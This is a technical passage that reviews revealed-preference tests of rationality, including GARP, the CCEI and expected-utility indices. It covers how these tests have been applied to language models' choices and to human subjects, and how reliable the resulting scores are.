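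Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 on five sets of gambles, three of them from Tversky. They wrote the amounts and probabilities in six formats, such as 7/24 or 29.16%. In each format, a model chose between the gambles in every pair 20 times, ten times in each order.

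They then calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two models explain the same data. One model required transitivity, in one of the two senses above, and the other allowed any probabilities. Song and colleagues counted a violation when the answers were more than about three times as likely under the unrestricted model. Only 11 of the 600 Bayes factors met this threshold. All 11 came from chat or instruct versions, which Meta had trained further to respond to users, rather than from base versions.

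Song and colleagues pooled the two orders in which each pair of gambles was listed, which makes this result less reassuring. If a model always picks the gamble listed first, it chooses each one 10 times out of 20 and passes both tests, as the coin-tosser does. Some of the base models may have passed this way. With only 20 answers per pair, a case without a violation may also be inconclusive.

### Choosing among 18 watches

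Tests on pairs can't show whether a preference changes when more options are available. Chang, Saito and Zhu (2026), in *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models*, used menus of two or more watches from a set of 18 Apple Watches. They prompted GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash to buy one for themselves and reply with only its number. Each watch's price was listed as one of its features, but there was no budget.

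The researchers used every menu of two or three watches and a 3% sample of the larger ones, 8,807 menus in all. They asked each model about each menu 2,000 times, in random order, which comes to more than 17 million answers per model.

Under random utility, adding a watch to a menu can never raise the probability of choosing one that was already there. Whenever a utility function ranks a watch first in the larger menu, it also ranks it first in the smaller one. This and similar conditions define the set of all choice probabilities that some random utility model could produce. Chang and colleagues measured the distance from each model's observed probabilities to the nearest point in that set:

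distance = √(Σ (observed probability − nearest allowed probability)²)

The sum covers every watch in every menu. The distance is hard to calculate because 18 watches have about 6.4 quadrillion possible rankings. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) discussed a similar distance as a possible index of rationality, along with the serious difficulty of computing it. Chang and colleagues found a formulation that took about two minutes per model, whereas existing methods had not finished after 24 hours.

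| Model | Distance | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 13.390 | 11.942 to 14.836 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 7.221 | 5.453 to 8.988 |

The test rejects random utility for both models (p < 0.001). The distances look large because they sum differences over thousands of menus. If every menu had two watches and contributed equally to the distance, GPT-6 Luna's probabilities would be off by about 10 percentage points and DeepSeek's by about 5.

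DeepSeek's choices are closer than GPT-6 Luna's to the set allowed by random utility, and the difference is significant at the 10% level. But a model can also get closer by choosing more randomly. Random utility allows picking every watch in a menu with equal probability, and it allows any mixture of two allowed patterns. If GPT-6 Luna had answered half of its questions at random, its distance would therefore have been at most 6.7, which is lower than DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's answers seem to have varied more, since its confidence interval is wider even though both models answered the same number of questions. Its smaller distance may therefore reflect more randomness rather than steadier tastes.

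The rejection could simply reflect near-random choices from long menus. Almost nine menus in ten had at least four watches. If a model compares two watches carefully but picks almost at random from a list of ten, it would pick a watch that loses every paired comparison about a tenth of the time from the long list, which random utility forbids. Reporting the distance separately for short and long menus would help to check this.

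### Reading preferences from token scores

The tests so far estimate probabilities by asking repeatedly. For a model whose weights are public, a tester can instead read the score z that it gives to each possible next token. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, show that choosing a token by the formula in the previous section is equivalent to a random utility model. Token i has utility

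U_i = z_i + T·ε_i

where T is the temperature and ε_i is random noise from a particular distribution, the Gumbel. The model picks the token with the highest U_i.

This equivalence holds for any scores, so it isn't evidence of stable preferences. Scores within one prompt always form a ranking, so a test of stability has to check whether the rankings from different prompts agree.

Buchanan and Foster asked 12 models to choose between investment portfolios by replying with a single letter. One portfolio might offer an expected return of 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and the other 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. Seven of the models had public weights. For the other five, the researchers mostly estimated the probability of each letter from repeated answers.

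In this table of results, 1 is a perfect score.

| Model | Transitivity | Same portfolio under both letters | Odds unchanged by a worse third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.983 | 0.001 | 0.322 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.957 | 0.014 | 0.644 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.994 | 0.088 | 0.824 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.986 | 0.797 | 0.327 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |
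| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.000 | 0.269 | 0.763 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 1.000 | 0.008 | 0.586 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.987 | 0.000 | 0.802 |

The models ranked portfolios consistently, and all of them favoured a portfolio with a higher return and less risk over one that was worse on both counts. But when A and B were the same portfolio, most models nearly always picked the same letter. The score for this test is

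1 − |P(A) − P(B)| / (P(A) + P(B))

so a model that picks A 99% of the time scores 0.02.

Buchanan and Foster argue that this bias has no economic cost, because both letters lead to the same portfolio. That is true when the portfolios are identical, but when they differ, the bias can change which one the model picks. Suppose being option A adds 2 to a portfolio's score, and the better of two portfolios would otherwise score 1 higher. The model picks the better portfolio 95% of the time when it is option A and leads by 3, but only 27% of the time when it is option B and trails by 1.

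Averaging over the two orders removes the bias and leaves the correct advantage of 1. Buchanan and Foster made this correction before scoring transitivity, so their high scores describe the average preference over both orders. A model's answer in a single order can still contradict that preference.

The last column of the table shows what happened when Buchanan and Foster added a portfolio worse than both of the others. Random utility models don't generally require the odds between two options to stay the same when a third is added, because the third option may take more choices from one than from the other. In this case it should take none, since anyone who likes higher returns and less risk would never pick it. A score of 0.122 means the odds changed about fifteenfold, and a score of 0.920 means they changed by about 17%. The model may still favour the same portfolio, only more or less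 strongly. They conclude that the order of preference is fairly stable but its strength is not.

They also fitted a simple utility function to the choices:

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

Here μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation, and a higher β means more aversion to risk. Every model was risk averse, with β ranging from 0.003 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.011 for Ministral 3 8B. According to these estimates, Qwen would choose an expected return of 10% with a standard deviation of 30% over an expected return of 6% with a standard deviation of 15%, and Ministral would choose the reverse. Buchanan and Foster used further training to move Llama 3.1 8B towards two chosen values of β, and its choices came close to both targets.

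### Fitting utilities to 500 outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested preferences over outcomes that varied far more than return and risk, from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. They repeated each question in both orders and combined the answers into a probability that the model would prefer one outcome to the other.

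They then fitted a random utility model that goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone. Each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², and

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has an average utility of 1, y has 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x with probability Φ(1), or 84%. A list of 500 outcomes has 124,750 pairs, and the formula describes them all with 1,000 numbers. To check the fit, Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the fitted utilities predicted the model's preferences.

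The fit improved with model size. Larger models also gave more decisive answers, and their rate of three-way cycles fell below 1%. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge in language models as they grow.

Fewer cycles could also mean less noise around a ranking that was there all along. Suppose a small model has a perfectly stable ranking but reports each pair correctly only with probability q. Three independent answers then form a cycle with probability

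q(1 − q)

which is 16% when q is 0.8 and just under 1% when q is 0.99. A falling cycle rate is what one would expect either way. For someone who relies on the answers the difference may not matter much, but it does matter for the claim that values emerge with scale.

Another objection is that models are sensitive to the order of the options. A model that always answers "A" gets a probability of 0.5 for every pair, so the fitted utilities represent it as indifferent. Mazeika and colleagues can partly answer this objection, because the larger models would not have looked so decisive if position had determined most of their answers. Position is more likely to matter when two outcomes are close in value. In Buchanan and Foster's test, which used identical options, even strong models such as Claude 4.6 Sonnet chose almost entirely by position. Small differences between fitted utilities are therefore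 less reliable than large ones.

Mazeika and colleagues also acknowledge that they mainly measured stated preferences. The models' answers had no consequences, and a model might act differently when carrying out a task.

### Giving a model time to reason

Song and colleagues and Buchanan and Foster made their models answer with a single token, which leaves no room for working anything out. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, compared models with and without extra reasoning before the answer. They tested the four axioms from which expected utility theory follows:

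- Completeness requires the model to be able to compare any two options.
- Transitivity rules out cycles.
- Continuity requires that if one option is better than a second and the second better than a third, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.
- Independence requires that a preference between two lotteries survive when the tester mixes both with the same third lottery in the same proportion.

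Models satisfied the axioms more often when they reasoned first, and this held across model families and sizes. Tak and colleagues conclude that models often fail even basic requirements of rationality without reasoning. Buchanan and Foster found high transitivity scores, but they used different questions and removed the effect of order before scoring, so the two results may not conflict.

It is less clear that reasoning gives a model steadier tastes. In simple choices between a gamble and a sure amount, Qwen3-4B with reasoning almost always chose the option with the higher expected payoff. Anyone who follows that rule satisfies all four axioms, so the model may have been consistent because it calculated the expected payoff each time. Lotteries over outcomes without a dollar value would be a harder test, since the model would first have to decide how much it likes each outcome.

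Tak and colleagues also used prompts to put models into emotional states. The prompts only modestly lowered the share of choices that satisfied the axioms, but they changed the choices a great deal. Models told to feel mild fear never gambled. A model can thus be nearly consistent within each prompt but have very different preferences across prompts.

### Comparing the failure rates

Film recommendations show a similar gap between pairs and larger menus. Upadhyay's *Do LLM Recommenders Obey Preference Axioms?* tested four open models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters on scenarios built from a set of film ratings. The models violated transitivity 5% to 13% of the time, independence of irrelevant alternatives 30% to 59% of the time, and contraction consistency 37% to 65% of the time. Contraction consistency requires that the best film on a long list remain the best on any shorter list that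 includes it.

Part of this gap comes from the tests. A model that picks at random between pairs of options produces a cycle in 25% of groups of three. When a list shrinks from three films to two and the model's earlier favourite is still on it, a model that picks at random switches to the other film 50% of the time. Violation rates of 10% on the first test and 20% on the second would therefore both be 40% of the chance rate.

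Across these studies, models are usually consistent about content, such as which portfolio or outcome is better, but less consistent when the tester changes the order, the framing or the other options on the menu. This contrast arises partly because testers pool the answers from both orders, which removes the effect of position from the transitivity score and leaves it visible only in tests designed to detect it.

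A tester could avoid this by also scoring each order separately and reporting how often the answer changes when two options swap places. People who ask a model for a decision usually ask once, with the options in one order, so that rate is more informative to them than the transitivity of an average over both orders.

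## Whether the score measures a lasting trait

The evidence only partly supports treating the CCEI as a lasting trait. People's scores on similar laboratory tests agree modestly, but they don't predict how consistently people shop. This matters for studies that link the CCEI to age, schooling or wealth, because they assume that the score mostly reflects the person rather than the day of the test or the screen used.

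### Testing the same people twice

A measure is reliable if people keep roughly the same positions relative to one another when they take the test again. The usual statistic is the intraclass correlation:

reliability = variance between people ÷ (variance between people + variance from measurement error)

The score's reliability is 1 if all the variation in scores comes from lasting differences between people, and 0 if all of it comes from error. By a common convention, reliability below 0.5 is poor, 0.5 to 0.75 is moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 is good, and above 0.9 is excellent.

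Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues (2022), in *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements*, calculated it for eight data sets with over 1,600 people in total. Three of the data sets were their own. People recruited online divided hypothetical money between themselves and their best friend, using three different displays. They clicked on a budget line in a diagram, moved a slider, and picked one of five ready-made divisions. In the first study, 53 people made 20 choices with each display and later repeated the whole test. In the second, 148 other people did the same with 40 choices per display. The table shows the reliability of the CCEI.

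| Comparison | 53 people, 20 choices | 148 people, 40 choices |
|---|---|---|
| Between displays, first round | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| Between displays, second round | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Diagram, first and second round | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Five options, first and second round | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Slider, first and second round | 0.28 | 0.43 |

No figure reaches 0.75, the minimum the researchers set in advance for the second study. The Houtman-Maks index did about as badly, with values from 0.31 to 0.64 when people repeated the test with the same display. The 0.07 is imprecise because the first study was small, but the larger study also found poor agreement between displays. The order in which two people rank for consistency may well reverse between the diagram and the slider.

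Four of the five published data sets contained only one test per person, so Nitsch and colleagues compared the scores from two halves of each person's choices. For the CCEI, this split-half reliability was 0.26 for the Berkeley gambling experiment and 0.50 for the Dutch panel. For the Houtman-Maks index, it was 0.44 for Berkeley and 0.16 for the Dutch panel. The full scores may be somewhat more reliable because they are based on twice as many choices.

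### Noisy scores or similar people

Low reliability can mean that the test is imprecise or that the people taking it barely differ. In this invented example, two groups of four people take a test twice, and everyone's score changes by 0.04.

| Group and test | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed group, first test | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Mixed group, second test | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
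| Similar group, first test | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Similar group, second test | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

The test is equally precise in both groups, but the intraclass correlation is 0.94 in the mixed group, where people keep their order, and only 0.11 in the similar group, where the order changes.

Nitsch and colleagues think that real subjects are like the similar group. Most people in all eight data sets chose quite consistently, which leaves little room for differences between them. This would be good for economic theory, because a utility function would describe most people's choices fairly well, but adding more budgets wouldn't fix the problem. They suggest making the decisions harder, for example with time pressure, so that people differ more.

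Part of their evidence is that a person's scores varied little between tests. On tests with at least 20 choices, scores typically varied by 15% of the average for the CCEI and 5% for the Houtman-Maks index. The Houtman-Maks figure fits their explanation well. The CCEI figure is less convincing, because 15% of an average near 0.9 is about 0.13, and the gap between the average person and the average random chooser in the Dutch study was only 0.22. For the CCEI, measurement error and a lack of differences between people probably both contribute.

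### From the laboratory to the supermarket

Repeating a task within an hour is a weak test of whether the score measures a lasting trait. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, tested whether consistency carries over to ordinary shopping. They had purchase records for frequent customers of a supermarket chain in southern China, 1,055 of whom agreed to take a gambling test with 22 budgets. From the records, the researchers calculated the monthly quantities and average prices of the meat and vegetables each customer bought over 24 months.

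The average CCEI was almost the same in the two settings, 0.941 for gambles and 0.946 for food. But customers' scores in the two settings were not detectably correlated, whether the researchers used the CCEI or the Houtman-Maks, money pump or minimum cost index.

Scores within each setting agreed better. Another 302 customers took tests with gambles, sharing, and food (ham and tomatoes). The rank correlations between their scores were 0.41 for gambles and sharing, 0.31 for gambles and food, and 0.25 for sharing and food. In the supermarket, correlations were only 0.11 to 0.19 between scores from different two-year periods, and −0.05 to 0.17 between scores from different pairs of food categories.

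Noise in the supermarket scores therefore explains part of the missing link between the settings. Measurement error weakens a correlation in a predictable way:

observed correlation = underlying correlation × √(reliability of one score × reliability of the other)

If the reliability is about 0.15 for the supermarket score and 0.5 for the gambling score, even a perfect underlying correlation would show up as only 0.27. A study of 1,055 people is easily large enough to detect that, so noise can't be the whole explanation. Shopping consistently and gambling consistently seem to be largely separate skills, at least as these tests measure them.

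The agreement within the laboratory may also come partly from people's habits for this kind of screen. Chen and colleagues identified people who chose near the middle when the two prices were similar. Of those who did so with gambles, 45% also did so when sharing, compared with 20% of the others. People may choose the middle because they prefer balance in both tasks, or because it is an easy way to get through 22 similar questions.

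How a tester builds the record of choices affects the score at least as much as who is shopping. In the study of anxiety by Crawford and Pless, the Danish households averaged only 0.51. Danes are unlikely to shop so much less consistently than people in southern China. In the Danish data, each day's shopping is a separate choice and each barcode is a separate good, which gives an average of 129 choices among hundreds of goods, whereas the Chinese data have 24 choices between two goods.

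### Asking people to reconsider

A tester can also ask someone whose choices contradict each other whether she wants to change any of them. The three-choice buyer took (4, 8) at prices (1, 2) and (9, 2) at prices (2, 1), spending 20 dollars each time. If she changes the second purchase to (6, 8), which also costs 20 dollars, the contradiction disappears and (9, 2) looks like a slip. If she instead changes the first purchase to (12, 4), the slip was (4, 8), and she likes the first good more than it seemed. If she reviews both purchases and keeps them, the violation is harder to attribute to carelessness.

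Breig and Feldman (2024), in *Revealing risky mistakes through revisions*, let people revise their choices between gambles. Nitsch and colleagues report that these revisions made the choices more consistent, and that the size of the effect depended on how the screen presented them. They tried the method with 97 people from their second study, who could revise 10 of the 40 choices in each of two rounds. After the revisions, the average CCEI fell slightly, by 0.025 in one round and 0.013 in the other, and the agreement between the rounds fell from 0.52 to 0.44.

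Nitsch and colleagues take this as evidence that slips are not the main cause of low reliability. But the computer picked the 10 choices at random, so many of them may not have conflicted with any other choice. It also moved the starting point on the budget line at random. People may have just chosen again and made new errors. Nitsch and colleagues accept that a more effective procedure might give a different result.

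In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked people which rules they wanted their decisions to follow, with a financial incentive to answer truthfully. 60% picked all six standard axioms on offer. The subjects then chose between lotteries, and the researchers showed them where their choices broke a rule they had picked. Many revised their choices to fit the rule. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball similarly showed 596 Cornell students the inconsistencies in their hypothetical retirement investments. After reconsidering, the students followed almost all of the axioms more closely.

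So much of the inconsistency in choices between lotteries seems to be unintended. The main doubt is whether the procedure nudges people towards following the axioms. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) describes such experiments as involving a kind of "education" or "preaching", and sets out the rival view that people may break the axioms deliberately and see nothing wrong with it. Nielsen and Rehbeck's design allows for deliberate violations, because subjects could also drop the rule and keep the choice.

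*When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) compared three other ways of identifying mistakes: checking for specific misunderstandings, for low confidence, and for patterns that also appear in a related task where they are clearly errors. The three methods flagged different choices, so they don't settle the matter.

Practice makes people's choices more consistent even if nobody points out the inconsistencies. In *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024), subjects chose from the same menus five times, and by the fifth time the vast majority made at most one choice that didn't fit a stable ranking. The supermarket customers' average score rose from 0.967 in the first half of their gambling test to 0.981 in the second. Someone who scores low on a short test may therefore score higher after a little more practice.

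### Tiredness, time of day and worry

If people's condition on the day had a large effect, two tests on the same day should agree much better than two tests months apart. Nitsch and colleagues found that the reliability of the CCEI was 0.52 between two rounds on the same day and 0.51 over about five months. The five-month figure used 80 choices on each occasion and the same-day figure used 40. Longer tests are usually more reliable, so the comparison could hide some change over the months. Even so, much of the difference that the test detects between people seems to last.

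Fatigue limits how long a test can be. In the study of 148 people, 10 said they were very tired after the first round and 29 after the second. The group's choices still became more consistent on average, so practice seems to have outweighed fatigue.

Chen and colleagues tested whether the supermarket customers' tastes changed between situations. They pooled purchases from two situations and checked whether the pooled record was less consistent than either part. Pooling always creates more chances for a violation, so they compared the result with random splits of the same purchases. Combining spring and autumn purchases lowered the CCEI by 0.012, compared with 0.009 for random splits. Combining purchases made at meal times with those made at other hours lowered it by 0.035, compared with 0.030. These effects are statistically significant but far too small to explain why some customers score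 much lower than others.

Crawford and Pless found a link between worry and more consistent shopping, which is the most direct evidence on anxiety. A one-unit increase on their scale for either stress or money worries was associated with a CCEI about 0.017 higher. They suggest that worried people take more care over shopping because it is something they can control.

One reason for caution is that about 98% of the prices needed for the test were missing, because a household bought only about eight of its several hundred products on a typical day. The researchers filled the gaps with prices drawn at random from those recorded for the same product. Scores also tend to fall as a household shops on more days, so worried people could score higher just by shopping less often. Crawford and Pless report that allowing for this made little difference.

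The survey took place once, in November 2015, while the purchases cover the whole year. The study therefore compares worriers with other people, and can't show whether the same person shops more carefully in an anxious month. To find out, a researcher would need to measure both worry and consistency repeatedly, or assign people at random to a stressful situation.

### What an unreliable score can still show

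Low reliability undermines the findings about groups less than one might think, because random error usually weakens an observed relationship instead of creating one. If the CCEI has a reliability of 0.5 and the other variable is measured perfectly, the observed correlation is about 71% of the underlying one. The link between consistency and wealth in the Dutch data could therefore be stronger than it looks. *Learning from Mistakes*, a study of a random sample of adults in Rwanda, found that inconsistent choices between gambles were related to people's real financial decisions, which would not happen if the inconsistencies were pure noise.

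This defence works best for large samples and randomized experiments. In a small study, only an unusually large correlation reaches statistical significance, so the published figure is probably an overestimate. The defence also assumes that the errors are unrelated to the outcome. If wealthier people are more used to reading graphs on a screen, for example, the test could exaggerate the link between wealth and consistency, and retesting the same people with the same graph would not reveal the bias.

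Judgements about individuals are much less safe. Suppose we test two people picked at random on two occasions. If the scores follow a normal distribution and the reliability is r, the same person comes out ahead both times with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the angle in radians. This is 86% when r is 0.9 but only 67% when r is 0.5, so the order would reverse one time in three. Real CCEIs bunch up near 1 and don't follow a normal distribution, but the figure gives an idea of the problem. With a reliability of 0.5, the Dutch scores would have a typical error of about 0.10, twice the largest gap between groups that Choi and colleagues estimated. An employer or a bank should not use such a score to choose between applicants.

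Combining a person's score with the group average gives a better forecast of her next score than using either alone. The combined forecast starts at the average and moves towards her score by a fraction of the gap equal to the reliability. If the average is 0.90, the reliability is 0.5 and she scored 0.70, the forecast is 0.80. When the reliability is below 0.5, the group average alone has a smaller expected squared error than her own score alone.

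### Retesting a language model

A language model with fixed weights doesn't change from day to day as a person does, so asking it the same questions again mainly measures the randomness in how it picks words, and at a temperature of 0 there is hardly any. A more useful retest would keep the model and the goods the same but draw new budgets, start a new conversation, and change the display or the wording of the prices. Testing the next version released under the same name would be closer to retesting a person after several months.

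Some of the experiments described earlier come close to testing whether the score measures a lasting trait. Researchers have run the same budget test 100 times, and GPT-3.5's consistency collapsed when they reworded the prices, which amounts to a failed retest. The closest equivalent to a temporary state is Tak and colleagues' emotional prompts, which lowered consistency only modestly.

One can also calculate an intraclass correlation across models, treating each model as a person. The four models that Wang and colleagues tested on gambles in three formats give a value of about 0.50, similar to the figures for people. With only four models, this is a rough estimate, and it mostly reflects the gap between the two large models and the two small ones. The two large models scored almost perfectly in every format, so their scores are very stable but can't be used to rank them.

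For a claim about one model, the spread of its scores across formats is more informative than a reliability coefficient. Qwen2.5-7B's scores on the gambling task differed by as much as 0.24 between formats, so reporting only one of them would be misleading.

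## Tests stricter than GARP

A chooser can pass GARP and still make choices that almost anyone would call mistakes. Suppose a buyer has 20 tokens to divide between two accounts, and a coin toss decides which one pays out. A dollar costs 1 token in the first account and 2 tokens in the second. She buys 4 dollars in the first and 8 in the second, so she has equal chances of getting 4 or 8 dollars. Buying 8 dollars in the first and 4 in the second would give her the same gamble for only 16 tokens. With all 20 tokens, she could have bought 10 dollars in the first and 5 in the second, which improves both the better and the worse outcome.

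Her choice violates stochastic dominance. One gamble dominates another if its chance of reaching each payoff level is at least as high, and higher for at least one level. Disliking risk is no reason to choose a dominated gamble. Yet her CCEI is 1, because the index measures consistency between purchases and she made only one.

### Adding the mirror image of each choice

Choi and colleagues detect such mistakes by adding a copy of every choice with the two accounts swapped. The copy of the buyer's choice is (8, 4) at prices (2, 1). At each set of prices, the other bundle would have cost 16 of her 20 tokens, so the two choices contradict each other and her CCEI falls to 0.80.

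She never made the second purchase. Adding it is justified only because the accounts are equally likely to pay, so someone who cares only about money should treat them alike. Adding a purchase this way would not be justified for chips and juice, or for accounts with unequal odds.

This test is complete when the two accounts are equally likely. If the doubled record satisfies GARP, Afriat's theorem guarantees a utility function U that rationalizes it. Adding the value of U at a bundle to its value at the mirror image gives a new function that also rationalizes the record and assigns both bundles the same value. Because the new function also increases with either payoff, it never ranks a dominated gamble higher.

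Testing the doubled record identifies people whom GARP alone would miss. Someone who puts everything into the first account always has a CCEI of 1. But if that account ever costs twice as much as the other, the mirror bundle costs half of what they spent, and their score on the doubled record is at most 0.50. Choi and colleagues found that 29 of their 1,182 Dutch subjects almost always chose the same end of the budget line.

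Across all subjects, the average CCEI fell from 0.881 to 0.733 when the mirrored data were added. The two scores correlated at 0.645, and differences between social groups looked similar with either. Doubling a record can only lower its CCEI, so part of the fall would occur for almost any imperfect chooser. To judge how bad 0.733 is, one would need the scores of random choosers on doubled records. An earlier draft by Choi and colleagues described the rate of dominance violations as low, so how serious the violations seem also depends on how one measures them.

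### What expected utility adds

With equal odds, expected utility theory requires the value of a bundle (x, y) to take the form

½u(x) + ½u(y)

where u is a single utility function for money. The value of an extra dollar in one account therefore can't depend on how much the other account would have paid. GARP allows any such dependence.

Suppose another buyer has 20 tokens on two occasions. At prices (1, 2) she buys (12, 4), and at prices (1, 3) she buys (5, 5). She bought more of the second account when its price rose. Her choices satisfy GARP, even when the mirrored data are added, because (12, 4) would have cost 24 tokens the second time and its mirror image even more.

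A risk-averse person who maximizes expected utility could not have made these choices. The first time, the buyer could have moved to (10, 5), and the second time to (8, 4). She did neither, so

u(12) − u(10) ≥ u(5) − u(4) ≥ u(8) − u(5)

The two dollars from 10 to 12 must then be worth at least as much as the three dollars from 5 to 8. This is impossible under risk aversion, which here means that no extra dollar is worth more than the one before.

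Polisson, Quah and Renou (2017), in *Revealed preferences over risk and uncertainty*, developed a test that doesn't assume risk aversion. A chosen bundle must be at least as good as infinitely many others on its budget. They prove that one needs to check only the bundles made up of payoffs that appear somewhere in the record, plus zero. For this buyer the payoffs are 0, 4, 5 and 12, and two comparisons imply all the rest:

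u(12) + u(4) > u(5) + u(5)

u(5) + u(5) > u(12) + u(0)

Utilities of 0, 2, 3 and 5 satisfy both, so she passes. Her fifth dollar is worth more to her than the first four are on average, so she fails when the tester also requires risk aversion.

Polisson and colleagues measure how close choices come to passing a test by shrinking the budgets, as the CCEI does. They reanalysed three gambling experiments, with a threshold of 0.9 for passing. More than 80% of the subjects in the two mainly student groups passed GARP, as did almost 60% of the Dutch panel. About half of those who passed GARP also fitted expected utility. In an earlier version of the paper, which covers only the Berkeley experiment, they found that random choices that satisfy GARP almost never fit expected utility. The theory therefore describes the behaviour of the subjects who fitted it far better than chance would.

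Simple habits can pass this test too. Spending half the tokens on each account maximizes expected utility when u is logarithmic. Splitting the tokens in the ratio of the two rates, as GPT-3.5 may have done, maximizes it when u(x) = √x.

### Where people fall short

In *Ever Since Allais*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2025) gave people in Berkeley and Los Angeles 50 budgets with three equally likely accounts. For each person, they calculated three versions of the CCEI, each based on a stricter standard than the last.

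| Standard | Scores above 0.95 | Perfect scores |
|---|---|---|
| Some utility function | 63.1% | 16.1% |
| A utility function that respects dominance | 28.0% | 0% |
| Expected utility | 16.1% | 0% |

Requiring choices to respect dominance causes the biggest drop. Dominance is harder to respect with three accounts than with two, because a person has to put the largest payoff in the cheapest account and the smallest in the most expensive.

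Economists have mostly blamed departures from expected utility on the independence axiom. In 1953 Maurice Allais described pairs of gambles in which people's choices conflict with this axiom, and most later theories relax it but keep consistency and dominance. Dembo and colleagues found that, for 85.1% of their subjects, the gap between a perfect score and the dominance score was larger than the further gap between the dominance score and the expected-utility score. They conclude that most departures from expected utility involve failures of requirements more basic than independence.

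They also found that everyone who violated GARP made at least one pair of choices that directly conflicted. This counts against theories that explain GARP violations by stable but intransitive preferences, because those theories allow longer cycles but not direct conflicts.

But the comparison probably understates violations of independence, because a dominated choice also lowers the expected-utility score. The buyer of (4, 8) scores 0.80 on both standards, so the gap is zero. When the tester shrinks the budgets enough to remove a person's worst dominance violation, the test may also stop detecting smaller violations of independence.

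### Changing prices instead of budgets

Echenique, Imai and Saito (2021), in *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization*, argue that shrinking budgets is the wrong way to measure distance from expected utility. The theory restricts how purchases respond to relative prices, and a smaller income leaves relative prices unchanged. Their index, e*, is the smallest e for which a risk-averse expected-utility maximizer could have made the choices after misjudging each relative price by a factor of at most 1 + e. It is 0 when the choices fit the theory exactly. They prove that allowing errors in the probabilities instead of the prices gives the same number.

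The buyer of (12, 4) and (5, 5) faced relative prices of 2 and 3. Her choices would make sense if she had seen both as about 2.45, a factor of 1.22 away from each, so her e* is 0.22. The buyer of (4, 8) would have to think that the second account was no more expensive than the first, an error by a factor of 2, so her e* is 1.

Andrews points out that such an index depends on the chosen payoffs only through their order. If the second buyer had chosen (6.6, 6.7), her e* would still be 1, although the mirror bundle would have saved her only 0.1 of her 20 tokens. Her CCEI on mirrored data would be 0.995. The price-based index measures how badly someone would have to misread a price, while the budget-based CCEI measures how much the mistake cost.

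Echenique and colleagues applied e* to the Dutch panel and two large American samples. Of 3,724 people, only 5 were exactly consistent with risk-averse expected utility. The median e* in the Dutch data was 2.73, so half the subjects would have had to misjudge some relative price by a factor of 3.7 or more. Like the CCEI, e* depends on the worst problem in the record. In one American sample, 172 people had identical scores because of a single budget on which one account cost about 4.6 times as much as the other.

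People who do well on GARP are only slightly more likely to do well on this index. The rank correlations between the CCEI and e* were −0.18, −0.11 and −0.35, where a negative sign means that the two measures agree. Among people with a CCEI of 1, e* varied as much as in the whole population, and many had made at least one dominated choice. In the sample with the 172 identical scores, the median was 0.889 on the CCEI and 0.730 on the budget-shrinking version for expected utility.

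The standard also affects which groups look more rational. Younger and better-educated Dutch subjects did better on e*, as they had on the CCEI, but Echenique and colleagues found no statistically significant differences in e* by sex or income.

These results don't clearly reject expected utility for most people. When Echenique and colleagues allowed for plausible errors in reading prices, they could reject the theory for at most 30% of the Dutch subjects and 11% and 21% of the subjects in the two American samples. They warn that these rates are very sensitive to how much error one allows.

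### When nobody states the odds

If the buyer doesn't know the odds, buying (4, 8) at prices (1, 2) may be sensible. Someone with logarithmic utility who gives the second account an 80% chance of paying would make this choice. Subjective expected utility requires only that one set of probabilities and one utility function explain all the choices.

Federico Echenique and Kota Saito published the exact condition for risk-averse choosers in 2015, and Andrews proposes using it to test language models. The tester lists pairs of payoffs from the record, with the larger payoff first in each pair. Each state of the world (here, which account pays) and each occasion must appear first as often as it appears second. For each pair, the tester divides the price of the larger payoff by the price of the smaller one. The record passes if the product of these ratios never exceeds 1 for any such list, which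 roughly means that the larger payoffs were cheaper overall.

The balancing removes everything the tester cannot see. If a chooser maximizes subjective expected utility, the price of payoff x in state s on occasion t is

p = μ_s u′(x)/λ_t

where μ_s is her probability for the state, u′(x) is the value of a little more money at x, and λ_t is the value of one more token on that occasion. In a balanced list, every μ and λ cancels. Only the ratios of u′ at the larger payoff to u′ at the smaller one remain, and risk aversion keeps each of these at or below 1.

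In the simplest case there are two states and two occasions. If the chooser buys more of payoff 2 on occasion a and more of payoff 1 on occasion b, the condition is

(p_2/p_1 on occasion a) × (p_1/p_2 on occasion b) ≤ 1

So payoff 2 must have been relatively no more expensive on occasion a than on occasion b.

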